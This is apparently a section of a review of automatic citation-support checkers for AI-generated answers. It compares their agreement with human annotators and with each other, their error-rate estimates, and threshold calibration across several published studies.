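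Farzi and colleagues tested an automatic judge of citation support on the RAGTIME reports, but they compared it with another automatic method rather than with people. Their judge was Llama 3.1 70B with a yes/no prompt and eight worked examples. Its ranking of systems by supported sentences had a tau of only 0.47 with the official scores, which came from Auto-ARGUE, a method that uses the same prompt with Llama 3.3 70B. Farzi and colleagues attribute the differences to the change of model version and to a different way of combining the verdicts. If they are right, those two changes were enough to reverse the order of roughly a quarter of the pairs of systems.

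## Do checkers agree with people as well as people agree with each other?

In most studies that report both kinds of agreement, checkers agree with people to within a few points of how often people agree with each other, and in several they agree more often. Few of these comparisons are fair, though, because the studies usually compare two people with each other but compare the checker with a consensus of several people, which is easier to match. Where a fairer comparison is possible, checkers did about as well as a second person on clinical quotes, better on one legal question and slightly worse on another, and much worse on answers about university policy.

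### The paired studies

Three of the studies concern medicine. In *Verifiable by Construction*, two people and a checker judged whether verbatim quotes back clinical claims. *VeriFact* (2025) checks clinical text written by a language model against the patient's health records. SourceCheckup, an automated pipeline, splits a medical answer into statements, fetches each cited source and asks GPT-4 whether the source supports the statement. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied it to 58,000 pairs of statements and sources in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*.

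Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, examined claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited YouTube videos. Three language models checked the claims by reading each video's transcript, title, description and upload date. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, built a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams, and scored how well the university's policy documents supported each answer.

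In *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024) took machine-written explanations of fact-checks, removed the citations to one passage, and asked people and models to find every sentence that should cite it.

| Study | Items and how the researchers chose them | Scale | People with each other | Checker with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | 70 pairs, by the checker's verdict | Three levels | κ 0.853 | One person: κ 0.858 and 0.810 |
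| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | 49 claims for people; 102 and 101 for checkers, balanced by one checker's verdict | Two levels | 87.8% | One person: 80.4–95.0% |
| Li and colleagues, fidelity | 137 laws | Labels for accuracy | 79.6% | One person: 87.6% |
| Li and colleagues, applicability | 204 laws | Labels for relevance to the claim | 88.2% | One person: 86.3% |
| *Verified Misguidance*, fidelity to source | 200 citations, by class of verdict | Five levels | α 0.811 | Majority of three: κ 0.858 |
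| Wu and colleagues | 400 pairs | Supported or not | 86.1% | Consensus of three: 88.7% |
| *VeriFact*, single claims | Claims in model-written summaries | Includes "supported" and "not addressed" | 88.5% | Ground truth from clinicians: 88.8% |
| Same, whole sentences | Sentences in the same summaries | Same | 84.7% | Same: 92.7% |
| Farinas and colleagues | 39 answers | 0 to 2 | Weighted κ 0.87 | Median of three: weighted κ 0.40 |
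| Xing and colleagues | 100 claims | Any number of sentences | α, in a chart only | Union of five: α, in a chart only |

The figures for SourceCheckup come from Everything PR News, a trade site that described the paper. The preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports 88% agreement with the doctors' consensus. The table leaves out the TREC 2024 study, which has no figure for agreement between people because its independent judge saw only disputed citations.

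### A consensus is easier to match than a person

Suppose three people each give the right yes/no verdict on 90% of citations, and their mistakes are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of citations. A checker that is right 85% of the time agrees with any one of them on 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 78%. Its agreement is lower because it is slightly less accurate than they are.

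The majority vote of the three people is right whenever at least two of them are, which is 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of the time. The checker agrees with that vote on 0.85 × 0.972 + 0.15 × 0.028 = 83% of citations. A paper that reported 83% agreement for the checker and 82% for people would seem to show that the checker does better than people, although it makes 15 mistakes per 100 citations and each person makes 10.

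| Compared with | A person who is right 90% of the time | A checker that is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One other person | 82% | 78% |
| The majority of three other people | 88% | 83% |

Each row of the table is a fair comparison, and the person scores higher than the checker in both. The misleading result comes from comparing the 82% agreement between two people in the first row with the checker's 83% agreement with the panel's majority in the second. A larger panel makes this comparison more misleading. Its majority is almost always right, so the checker's agreement with it approaches 85%, while agreement between two people stays at 82%.

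The example assumes that the three people make mistakes independently. If they are all lenient in the same way, their majority vote will be lenient too and will remove fewer errors, so the advantage of comparing a checker with a consensus is smaller.

SourceCheckup's figures mix the two rows in this way. On average, two doctors agreed with each other 86.1% of the time. If the doctors' consensus was a simple majority on a yes/no verdict, all three agreed on about 79% of the statement-source pairs and split two to one on the other 21%. The average doctor would then match the majority 93% of the time, well above the checker's 88.7%, but the 93% is inflated because each doctor's own vote counts toward the majority.

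A fairer figure would be the checker's average agreement with a single doctor. Given the two published percentages, this could be anywhere from 82% to 89%, depending on where the checker's errors fell. An error on a unanimous pair means it disagreed with all three doctors, while an error on a split pair means it still agreed with one. If the checker sided with the majority on more than about 69% of the split pairs, more of its errors must have been on unanimous pairs, and it agreed with individual doctors less often than they agreed with each other. Below that threshold, it agreed with them more often than they agreed with each other. So we can't tell from these figures whether SourceCheckup is better or worse than another doctor. The sample size adds further doubt, since with 400 pairs the 95% interval around 88.7% runs from about 85% to 91%.

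*VeriFact* has the same problem. It concludes that its checker performs as well as individual clinicians, but it compares pairs of clinicians with each other and the checker with a ground truth made from clinicians' labels. If three clinicians labelled every item, an average clinician would match the majority label on about 94% of single claims and 92% of whole sentences. The checker matched the ground truth on 88.8% of claims and 92.7% of sentences, so it would be about five points behind on claims and about level on sentences.

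The 92.7% is also the best result among the settings that the researchers tried, so if they chose the setting on the same labels, part of its lead is luck. Most sentences in the model-written summaries were supported by the records, and the checker never labelled a sentence "not addressed". It could therefore reach high raw agreement even if it can't recognise a sentence that the records don't mention.

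In *Verified Misguidance*, the checker's kappa with the majority is 0.858, and the alpha among the three annotators is 0.811. An average annotator's kappa with the majority would be about 0.91, halfway between 0.811 and 1, because chance-corrected agreement follows roughly the same rule as raw agreement. The 95% interval for the checker's kappa is 0.789 to 0.914, so the checker could be about as good as an average annotator by this measure, or clearly worse. As with the doctors, the majority used for the 0.91 includes each annotator's own vote.

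Xing and colleagues formed their human reference differently, by pooling every sentence that any of five crowd workers had chosen. This can make a checker look worse than it is. Suppose four workers choose only sentence 3 and the fifth chooses sentences 3 and 5. The reference then contains both sentences, so a checker that chooses only sentence 3 disagrees with it, even though the checker agrees exactly with four of the five workers.

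A different step in the calculation favours the checker. Xing and colleagues gave the same label to every sentence that hadn't originally carried the citation. If the citation was originally on sentence 9, a checker's choice of 7 and 9 counts as identical to people's choice of 5 and 9. They describe this step only for the comparison with checkers. The two effects work in opposite directions, and the published charts don't show which is larger. Language models did agree with people much better than entailment models did, probably because the language models were given the whole explanation and the entailment models were given one sentence at a time.

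### Samples drawn by the checker's own verdict

To get enough bad citations into a sample, many researchers let the checker sort the citations first and then draw a fixed number from each group. This method works well for measuring how often the checker's warnings are right, but poorly for measuring how many bad citations it misses, because those are hidden among the many it accepted.

One sample in Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's audit had 101 claims, of which the Gemini 3 Flash checker had flagged 51 and accepted 50. The annotator confirmed 46 of the flags and all 50 acceptances, so the checker had missed none of the unsupported claims in the sample. But the three checkers flagged only between 3.7% and 18.7% of the 11,943 claims in the full audit, so flagged claims were heavily overrepresented in the sample.

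Suppose a checker flags 50 of 1,000 claims and accepts the other 950. People review a balanced sample of the 50 flagged claims and 50 accepted ones. They find that 45 of the flags are right and find no errors among the accepted claims, so they agree with the checker on 95% of the sample. But finding no errors in 50 accepted claims rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 6%. As many as 55 of the 950 accepted claims could still be bad, in which case the checker missed more than half of the bad claims.

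*Verifiable by Construction* publishes enough detail to correct for its sampling. Three tables each compare two raters' verdicts, and together they determine how all the raters split on the 70 sampled pairs. The third table's heading describes it as another comparison with the checker, but its totals match the two annotators. The paper also reports the checker's verdicts on all 7,049 claims with usable quotes, so one can estimate what agreement would have been on a sample with the same mix of verdicts as the full set.

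| Checker's verdict | Pairs in the sample | Share of all claims | The two annotators agreed | Checker matched annotator 1 | Checker matched annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full support | 30 | 55% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Partial support | 30 | 43% | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| No support or contradicted | 10 | 2% | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Agreement in the sample | 70 | | 91.4% | 91.4% | 88.6% |
| Estimated agreement on all claims | | 100% | 95.2% | 93.9% | 92.3% |

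The correction raises all three figures because the sample contained too many of the claims that the raters found hard. It raises agreement between the annotators most. The checker agreed with people 1.4 points less often than they agreed with each other in the sample, and an estimated 2.1 points less often across all claims. The change is small and rests on very few disagreements, but it shows that the choice of sample can affect the two kinds of agreement differently.

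In the table's most reassuring result, both annotators accepted all 30 of the claims that the checker had called fully supported. But with only 30 claims, the true error rate among claims the checker accepted could still be close to 10%, or about 370 of 3,902.

### What a few dozen items can establish

To show that a checker agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, a study needs an interval for the difference between the two figures. None of the paired studies in the table reports one, but it can be calculated for *Verifiable by Construction* from the reconstructed verdicts. The two annotators and the checker all gave the same label to 60 of the 70 pairs. On the other 10, the checker was the odd one out four times, annotator 2 four times and annotator 1 twice. If the 70 pairs are treated as a simple random sample, the 95% interval for the 1.4-point gap runs from the checker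 being about 8 points worse than a second person to about 5 points better.

So the kappas of 0.81 to 0.86 are compatible both with a checker that could replace a second annotator and with one that is noticeably worse. At this rate of disagreement, narrowing the interval to 2 points on either side would take about 750 pairs. The annotators were two of the paper's authors. They labelled the pairs independently and without seeing the checker's verdicts, but they probably shared a clearer idea of "partial support" than two outsiders would, which would raise their agreement with each other.

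In all 14 disagreements between the checker and an annotator, the checker gave the lower label. When the two annotators disagreed, annotator 1 was stricter four times and annotator 2 twice. A checker that is always the stricter one behaves differently from a second person, even when the kappas are nearly identical. Erring on the strict side is better for a user who wants to catch weak citations, and rewording the prompt might make the checker somewhat less strict.

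In Li and colleagues' legal audit, the model agreed with the main expert on fidelity for 11 more laws than the second expert did, a lead of 8 points. Whether chance could explain that lead depends on how often the model and the second expert disagreed with the main expert on the same laws. If the model disagreed only where the second expert also did, the interval for the lead is about 3 to 13 points. If they never disagreed with the main expert on the same law, it is about −2 to 18 points. The published percentages aren't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

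In the video audit, the annotators agreed on 43 of 49 claims, or 87.8%, but with so few claims the 95% interval is wide, from about 76% to 94%. Five of the six figures for agreement between a checker and a person fall inside that interval, from 80.4% for Grok 4.1 Fast with annotator 1 to 94.1% for GPT-5.2 with annotator 2. With an interval this wide, it would be hard to show that a checker differs from people. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello say that the annotators labelled these claims "together", so they may have conferred, which would raise the agreement between them.

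Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello considered 87.8% agreement high enough to let one person label each of the remaining claims. This saved time but made disagreements hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 agreed with annotator 2 on 94.1% of claims and with annotator 1 on only 82.4%. It flagged 12 claims that annotator 1 had accepted, and they think it applied its rule against overstated claims more strictly than the annotator did. They may well be right, but the two annotators labelled different claims, so annotator 1 could also have had the harder set or made more mistakes. A second label on the same claims would have helped separate these explanations.

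The 49 claims with two human labels would have allowed a direct comparison between checkers and people, but the published figures for annotator 1 combine them with 53 others. The human figure and the checker figures therefore come from different samples.

### Matching averages with different verdicts

A checker's average score can't validate it just by being close to the human average, though studies sometimes use it that way. Figures from Farinas and colleagues show why. Three people and GPT-5.4 scored 39 of the chatbot's answers from 0 to 2 for *groundedness*, meaning how well the policy documents supported the answer. GPT-5.4 received the same rules, three scored examples and the passages the chatbot had retrieved. The people's average was 1.632 and the model's was 1.667, a difference of less than 2% of the scale.

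GPT-5.4 agreed with people much less closely on individual answers than on average scores. It matched the people's median score on 28 of the 39 answers, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. The averages were close because scores that were too high and too low nearly cancelled out, which doesn't help a student who relies on a single answer.

Skewed labels can't explain the gap between the checker and the people, although they can lower kappa and most of these answers scored 2. The three people scored the same answers, and their pairwise weighted kappas averaged 0.87. They were unanimous on 35 of the 39. The checker agreed far less, even though it was compared with a consensus, which is easier to match than a single person.

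This sample is even smaller than the one in *Verifiable by Construction*, but it supports a firmer conclusion because the gap is large. The 95% interval for the checker's exact agreement runs from about 56% to 84%, while each pair of people agreed on roughly 90% or more of the items. A few dozen items are enough to reveal a large shortfall, but not to establish that a checker and a person are equally good. The finding applies to this model with this prompt on one small set of policy documents.

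Farinas and colleagues then had the same people score a second set of answers to the same questions, from a version of the chatbot's model that stored its numbers at full precision and ran on a different service. GPT-5.4's weighted kappa for groundedness hardly changed, at 0.39, but alpha among the three people fell from 0.89 to 0.66. The checker was closer to the human level of agreement on the second set only because people agreed less with each other about those answers.

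Xing and colleagues provide another case in which similar averages led to different conclusions. They scored each explanation by how well the sentences that annotators chose matched the sentences that had originally carried the citation, using F1. A high score suggests that the explanation cites its evidence accurately. For explanations that GPT-4 had written, they compared two ways of selecting the evidence:

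| Who looked for the missing citations | Evidence selected by people | Evidence selected by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The crowd workers' average score over both rows of evidence is 0.69, and GPT-4's is 0.66. However, the crowd workers' results favour evidence selected by GPT-4, while GPT-4's results favour evidence selected by people. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3 over 100 claims, so chance may explain part of this reversal. The models are also several generations old. Still, GPT-4 agreed with people better than the other checkers did in this study, and a researcher who used it instead of the crowd workers would have reached the opposite conclusion about which evidence to use.

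## Do checkers with equal scores give the same verdicts?

Two attribution checkers can have nearly the same benchmark score and still reject quite different citations. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared five checkers. The best two had balanced accuracies of 77.4% and 76.2%, but on 5 of 14 datasets, both rejected fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected. Studies from 2026 found similar disagreement among newer models. The disagreement is worst for unsupported citations, which are the ones a checker is supposed to find.

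### The same score, different rejections

Godbole and Jia used the validation part of LLM-AggreFact and treated the four parts of RAGTruth as separate datasets, for a total of 14. They tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three MiniCheck models (Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and the smaller MiniCheck-FT5 and MiniCheck-RoBERTa), all with a threshold of 0.5. The 77.4% is Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's score and the 76.2% is GPT-4-turbo's. When the published scores for the 14 separate datasets are averaged, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B gets 76.7% and GPT-4-turbo gets 76.9%, so the two are about equally good by this measure.

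Godbole and Jia compared the two checkers' verdicts by dividing the number of claims both rejected by the number at least one rejected. This overlap was below 50% on 5 datasets and below 65% on 9. An overlap of 50% corresponds to a class-specific agreement of 0.67 on "unsupported". The calculation doesn't use human labels, so wrong labels can't explain the result.

Two checkers can have equal scores and still reject mostly different citations. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 citations are unsupported. Two checkers each catch 70 of these and wrongly reject 90 of the 900 good ones, so both have a balanced accuracy of 80%. If their mistakes are independent, both will reject the same 49 bad citations and 9 good ones. Those 58 are 22% of the 262 citations that at least one checker rejects. If 500 of the citations were unsupported and the error rates stayed the same, this overlap would be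 45%. Godbole and Jia likewise found less overlap on the nine datasets where under a quarter of the claims were unsupported.

The two leading checkers also made different kinds of mistakes. The table shows the percentage of supported claims each accepted and the percentage of unsupported claims each rejected, calculated from the published error rates.

| Dataset | GPT-4-turbo: accepted / rejected | Balanced accuracy | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B: accepted / rejected | Balanced accuracy |
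|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 68.5 / 53.1 | 60.8 | 53.2 / 66.8 | 60.0 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 74.4 / 85.5 | 80.0 | 64.7 / 90.7 | 77.7 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 96.3 / 40.7 | 68.5 | 91.6 / 52.5 | 72.1 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 97.8 / 28.8 | 63.3 | 94.0 / 30.5 | 62.3 |
| RAGTruth, business descriptions | 92.6 / 76.9 | 84.7 | 80.8 / 82.4 | 81.6 |

On ExpertQA, the scores of GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B differ by less than a point, but the two checkers tend toward opposite errors. GPT-4-turbo missed 47% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 32% of the supported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B missed 33% and wrongly rejected 47%. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B would therefore suit someone who wants to catch bad citations, and GPT-4-turbo someone who wants to avoid needless reviews.

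GPT-4-turbo was usually the more lenient of the two checkers, accepting more of the supported claims on 13 of the 14 datasets. Its error rates were much less consistent, and it accepted 15% of the unsupported claims in FactCheck-GPT but 71% in AggreFact-CNN. A user could therefore have guessed which checker would be stricter on new material, but not how many unsupported claims either would accept.

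### Error rates that come out too high or too low

Researchers often use a checker to estimate what percentage of a system's claims are unsupported. Godbole and Jia compared such estimates with the percentages found by human annotators. The table shows a few of their results for individual systems.

| System and material | People | GPT-4-turbo | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
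| One system in TofuEval-MediaSum, sentences | 19.2 | 6.3 | 15.7 | 31.4 |
| Same system, whole summaries | 49.0 | 19.2 | 40.4 | 78.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, answers to questions | 3.6 | 21.0 | 26.2 | 32.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, business descriptions | 19.5 | 28.5 | 50.8 | 58.1 |
| Bing Chat in ExpertQA | 16.7 | 34.1 | 44.0 | 57.1 |
| A system based on GPT-4 in ExpertQA | 20.3 | 9.8 | 18.7 | 46.9 |

The errors are larger for whole summaries because a summary counts as unsupported if any of its sentences does. On TofuEval-MediaSum, GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa have almost the same balanced accuracy, 68.5% and 68.8%. Yet one checker judged 19% of this system's summaries unsupported, and the other judged 79% unsupported.

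Simple arithmetic explains most of these differences. Let *p* be the true share of unsupported claims, *d* the share of them that the checker rejects, and *f* the share of supported claims that it wrongly rejects. The checker then reports an error rate of

*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*

About 20% of the claims in TofuEval-MediaSum are unsupported. GPT-4-turbo rejects 41% of those and 4% of the rest, so the formula gives about 11%. MiniCheck-RoBERTa rejects 63% and 25%, which gives about 33%. An estimate is right only if there are as many false alarms as misses. When unsupported claims are very rare, even a small *f* produces more false alarms than there are unsupported claims, so the estimate is too high. For example, the true rate for Llama 2 70B's answers to questions is 3.6%, but the estimates are 21% or more.

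Checkers often overstate error rates more for some systems than for others, so they can rank the systems wrongly. In ExpertQA, people found similar error rates for Bing Chat and the system based on GPT-4, but GPT-4-turbo, used as a checker, put Bing Chat's rate more than three times as high. ExpertQA's labels are doubtful, so they may account for part of this difference.

Godbole and Jia counted a pair of systems as wrongly ordered if the labels showed a statistically significant difference and the checker's verdicts didn't, or the reverse. On the eight datasets with at least six systems, this happened for an average of 26% of pairs with GPT-4-turbo and 20% with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. In TofuEval-MediaSum, the labels showed no significant differences among 15 pairs, but GPT-4-turbo's verdicts showed five. In TofuEval-MeetingBank, the labels showed five significant differences. GPT-4-turbo's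 verdicts showed two of these, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's showed none. The published tables contain only one significant difference in the wrong direction.

These results are consistent with the good rankings at TREC, where the runs varied widely in quality. Most datasets in LLM-AggreFact have only a few systems, many of them similar, and Godbole and Jia warn that such benchmarks may be unable to test rankings properly. But in LFQA, where the systems' labelled error rates ranged from 7% to 79%, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B ranked all 15 pairs of systems correctly.

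### Correcting the rate without correcting the verdicts

Godbole and Jia tried three ways to improve Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's estimates on RAGTruth. Each used human labels for one system's claims to correct the estimates for the other five systems.

The first method, adjusted counts, reverses the formula above. If *q* is the reported error rate, the corrected estimate is (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*), limited to values between 0 and 1. The second method moves the threshold until the error rate the checker reports for the labelled system matches the rate from human labels. The third picks the threshold with the best balanced accuracy. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points, with each system used in turn as the labelled one.

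| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | Adjusted counts | Threshold matched to the error rate | Threshold with best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Summaries of recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business descriptions | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Only the matched threshold helped on all four. Adjusted counts failed when the labelled system made few errors. Just 0.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo's claims in the CNN/Daily Mail summaries were unsupported, so *d* was estimated from very few claims, and the corrected rates were off by 66 points on average. When the labelled system's error rate was about 5% or more, the same method reduced the average error on these summaries to around 2 points.

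The threshold with the best balanced accuracy made the estimates worse. This can happen because balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, however rare one of them is. Suppose 5% of claims are unsupported, and a higher threshold catches 20 points more of them but also wrongly rejects 10 points more of the supported claims. Balanced accuracy rises by 5 points, but per 100 claims the checker correctly rejects one more and wrongly rejects 9.5 more.

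The matched threshold makes false alarms and misses equal in number on the labelled system, so the total number of claims flagged as unsupported is correct, but individual verdicts can still be wrong. The threshold is therefore good enough for estimating how often a system makes unsupported claims, but not for deciding which citations a reader should distrust.

### Copied wording and distant evidence

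Godbole and Jia also looked for features of a claim that predict the checkers' mistakes. One feature was how closely the claim copies the source, measured as the share of the claim's consecutive word pairs that also appear in the source.

An invented source reads, "The company cut 300 jobs in Leeds and 40 in York." The false claim "The company cut 300 jobs in York" has six pairs of adjacent words, and all six occur in the source. The claim "Hundreds of Leeds staff lost their jobs" is supported, but none of its word pairs occur in the source. A checker that relied on matching these pairs would accept the false claim and reject the supported one.

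The checkers missed more unsupported claims when the wording was close to the source. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims whose wording overlapped most with the source. They also rejected more supported claims when the wording was far from the source.

This doesn't prove that the checkers rely on matching words, because an unsupported claim that copies nearly everything from its source is usually wrong in one small detail, which any reader would find hard to spot. A better test is to change the wording while keeping the meaning. Godbole and Jia cite work by Ramprasad and Wallace in which such edits changed checkers' scores, which is more direct evidence that wording matters.

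Word overlap can't fully explain this, though. In the SciFact pairs used by Goo and colleagues, refuting passages shared almost as many words with the claims as supporting passages (0.055 against 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1). AttrScore-3B still scored the supporting passages much higher on average, at 0.83 against 0.50 for the refuting ones. However, in a different dataset, its average was only 0.20 for unrelated passages from the same paper as the right one. Passages on the right subject therefore seem to get a higher score even when they contradict the claim.

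Checkers with a short input limit can also miss support that is spread across a long source. The software scores the claim against each chunk of the document and keeps the highest score. If the first page of a report says that a clinic opened in 2015 and the last page says that it closed in 2021, no single chunk supports the claim that the clinic closed after six years, although the whole document does.

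Godbole and Jia tested whether splitting documents changes a checker's verdicts. They ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which can read every document in LLM-AggreFact whole, once on whole documents and once on chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). On documents of more than 500 words, splitting reduced the share of claims the checker accepted by about 6 percentage points on average.

| Dataset | Supported claims accepted: whole / split | Unsupported claims rejected: whole / split | Balanced accuracy: whole / split |
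|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 84.4 / 63.3 | 86.5 / 90.6 | 85.5 / 76.9 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 92.3 / 83.0 | 24.4 / 37.8 | 58.4 / 60.4 |
| RAGTruth, business descriptions | 80.9 / 71.5 | 82.7 / 85.9 | 81.8 / 78.7 |

As expected, the changes were concentrated in claims whose evidence seemed to be spread across the document. For these claims, the best chunk contained fewer of the claim's word pairs than the whole document did. On 8 of 11 datasets, splitting changed more than 10% of verdicts on such claims from "supported" to "unsupported". The opposite change stayed below 5% on every dataset.

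Balanced accuracy can hide this effect. On AggreFact-CNN, it rose after splitting because the checker had been accepting too many claims and now rejected more of both the supported and unsupported ones. A developer who looked only at the score might conclude that splitting helps and miss that the checker now rejects 17% of supported claims, up from 8%.

Goo and colleagues warn that reading only the beginning of a passage can raise the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold. For two of their checkers, they used overlapping windows of 600 characters, which avoids that error but still fails when a claim combines facts too far apart to fit in one window.

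### One set of answers, five error rates

Goo and colleagues carried the comparison over to newer systems. They had four open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families answer scientific questions with citations. The models worked with the prompts of two published research tools, OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and also without either tool. Five checkers then judged the same answers:

- AttrScore-3B, the small attribution model, was the most lenient.
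- OpenScholar's own citation check, GPT-4o and RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating answers based on retrieved text, came in between.
- DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model, was the strictest.

The share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% with the most lenient checker to between 14 and 18% with the strictest. Part of this range may come from tool use, since the 3% is for models working without tools, which had the lowest rates. But even for the same set of answers, the rate varied by a factor of three to six depending on the checker.

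Goo and colleagues think that much of the increase is false alarms, because DeBERTa-NLI accepted only 25% of the supported claims in SciFact. That is plausible, but the SciFact figure doesn't apply to these answers. If the model had also rejected three-quarters of the supported citations here, it would have flagged at least three-quarters of all citations, but it flagged 18% or less. Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so the true rate is unknown.

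A published error rate from a single checker is therefore hard to interpret. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge citations in research reports written by 14 models. The share of citations it judged factually supported ranged from 24% to 77% across the models. The team had calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but no second checker judged the same reports. The large gap between the best and worst models may well be real, but a stricter or more lenient judge could have produced very different percentages.

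Goo and colleagues compared three of the checkers on 300 cited sentences to see whether they flagged the same citations. Agreement was 0.90 to 0.96 on "supported" but only 0.27 to 0.30 on "unsupported". Readers can recover the underlying counts from the published figures and use them to calculate the highest agreement possible between checkers that flag such different numbers of citations.

| Checkers | Flagged by each | Flagged by both | Agreement on "unsupported" | Highest possible |
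|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| AttrScore-3B and DeBERTa-NLI | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI | 20 and 53 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The three agreement figures are nearly equal, but the checkers disagree for different reasons. DeBERTa-NLI flagged 9 of the 13 citations that AttrScore-3B flagged, plus 44 others, so much of their disagreement comes from DeBERTa-NLI being stricter. AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o were similarly lenient but flagged mostly different citations. Changing a checker's threshold could therefore raise agreement in the first pair but would help much less in the second. All three figures are uncertain because so few citations were flagged, and the 95% interval for agreement between AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

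The same three checkers were almost equally good at separating supported from unsupported claims in SciFact, with areas under the curve of 0.88 for AttrScore-3B, 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for DeBERTa-NLI. Goo and colleagues therefore chose AttrScore-3B for its low running cost and tried to control its mistakes through the threshold.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Their method, *split conformal calibration*, sets the threshold so that the checker should catch a chosen share of unsupported citations. With 25 labelled examples and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

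1. Collect 25 citations that people have labelled unsupported.
2. Score each one with the checker and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply the number of examples plus one by the target, and round up. Here 26 × 0.9 = 23.4, which becomes 24.
4. Use the 24th-lowest score as the threshold.
5. Flag every new citation that scores at or below it.

The method works because a new unsupported citation from the same source as the 25 examples is equally likely to score in any of the 26 positions among them, from below the lowest to above the highest. In 24 of those positions its score is no higher than the threshold, so the checker catches it with a probability of 24/26, or 92%. This holds even if the checker's scores aren't accurate probabilities.

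Adding one in the third step matters when there are few examples. In a simulation with 25 examples, the conformal threshold caught 92% of new unsupported citations, while a threshold set to catch 90% of the examples caught 85% of new ones. With 200 examples, the difference almost disappeared. The method needs at least nine examples for a 90% target, because with fewer, the calculated position is past the end of the list of scores.

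The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of examples, so any one set may give a lower catch rate. It also depends on the new citations resembling the examples. Goo and colleagues took their examples from QASA, a collection of questions about research papers, and paired each answer with another passage from the same paper. These pairs are easy to recognise as unsupported, and AttrScore-3B gave them an average score of 0.20.

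They then applied the thresholds to 71 harder pairs from SciFact, in which the passage is about the claim but contradicts it. These pairs scored 0.50 on average, so many of them were above a threshold set on the easy examples.

| Target | Threshold | Easy pairs caught | Harder pairs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
| 98% | 0.63 | 98% | 61% |

The 37% comes from a small sample, but its 95% interval goes no higher than 48%. Catching 90% of the harder pairs required a threshold of 0.83, which is also the average score of SciFact's *supported* claims. At that threshold, the checker would flag about 46% of the citations in the models' answers, compared with 3 to 6% for the two research tools at the original threshold. Avoiding this trade-off would require a checker that separates the hard cases better, not just a better way of choosing the threshold.

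Goo and colleagues describe the contradicting passages as close to the hardest case and expect real citation errors to fall in between. They recommend recalibrating on at least 200 *flagged* citations from the system in question. Taken literally, this wouldn't raise a threshold that is too low, because every flagged citation scores at or below the old threshold and a new one calculated from them can't be higher. The sample would omit the unsupported citations that scored above the old threshold.

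People would have to label a random sample of all citations instead. That is a lot of work if unsupported citations are rare. If 5% are unsupported, finding 200 of them would take about 4,000 labels.

### Which errors recur

Most of the checkers discussed so far date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones with close scores also make different errors. Hobbs and Hinson's system scored 80.0% on a sample of 2,992 claims, and a general frontier model that is one of its components scored 79.6% by itself. The full system accepted 2.7 points more of the supported claims than that model did and rejected 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson also cite a 2026 study by Do Rosario and Atef in which a decision model and a frontier model were statistically tied on 495 claims but made different errors.

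The gap can be much wider outside benchmarks. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's answer engine, used MiniCheck and a language model to check 2,000 claims. MiniCheck flagged 28.8% as unsupported and the language model 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7%, nearly four-fifths of the language model's total, so most of the disagreement came from MiniCheck being stricter. Both flagged claims at the highest rate in answers about finance, and the audit treats differences between subjects as more reliable than the rates themselves.

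The audit concentrates on the 8.7% that both checkers flagged. This is a sensible way to find likely errors, but checkers can agree and both be wrong. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of the related task of spotting invalid references, two language models gave the same verdict on 894 of 1,119 entries, and both were wrong on 274 of those. Most of these shared errors were false alarms about valid references. Agreement can be more reliable when both models are confident. In about 20% of cases, two of the models in Hobbs and Hinson's system were both highly confident that a claim was supported, and 98.7% of these verdicts matched the label.

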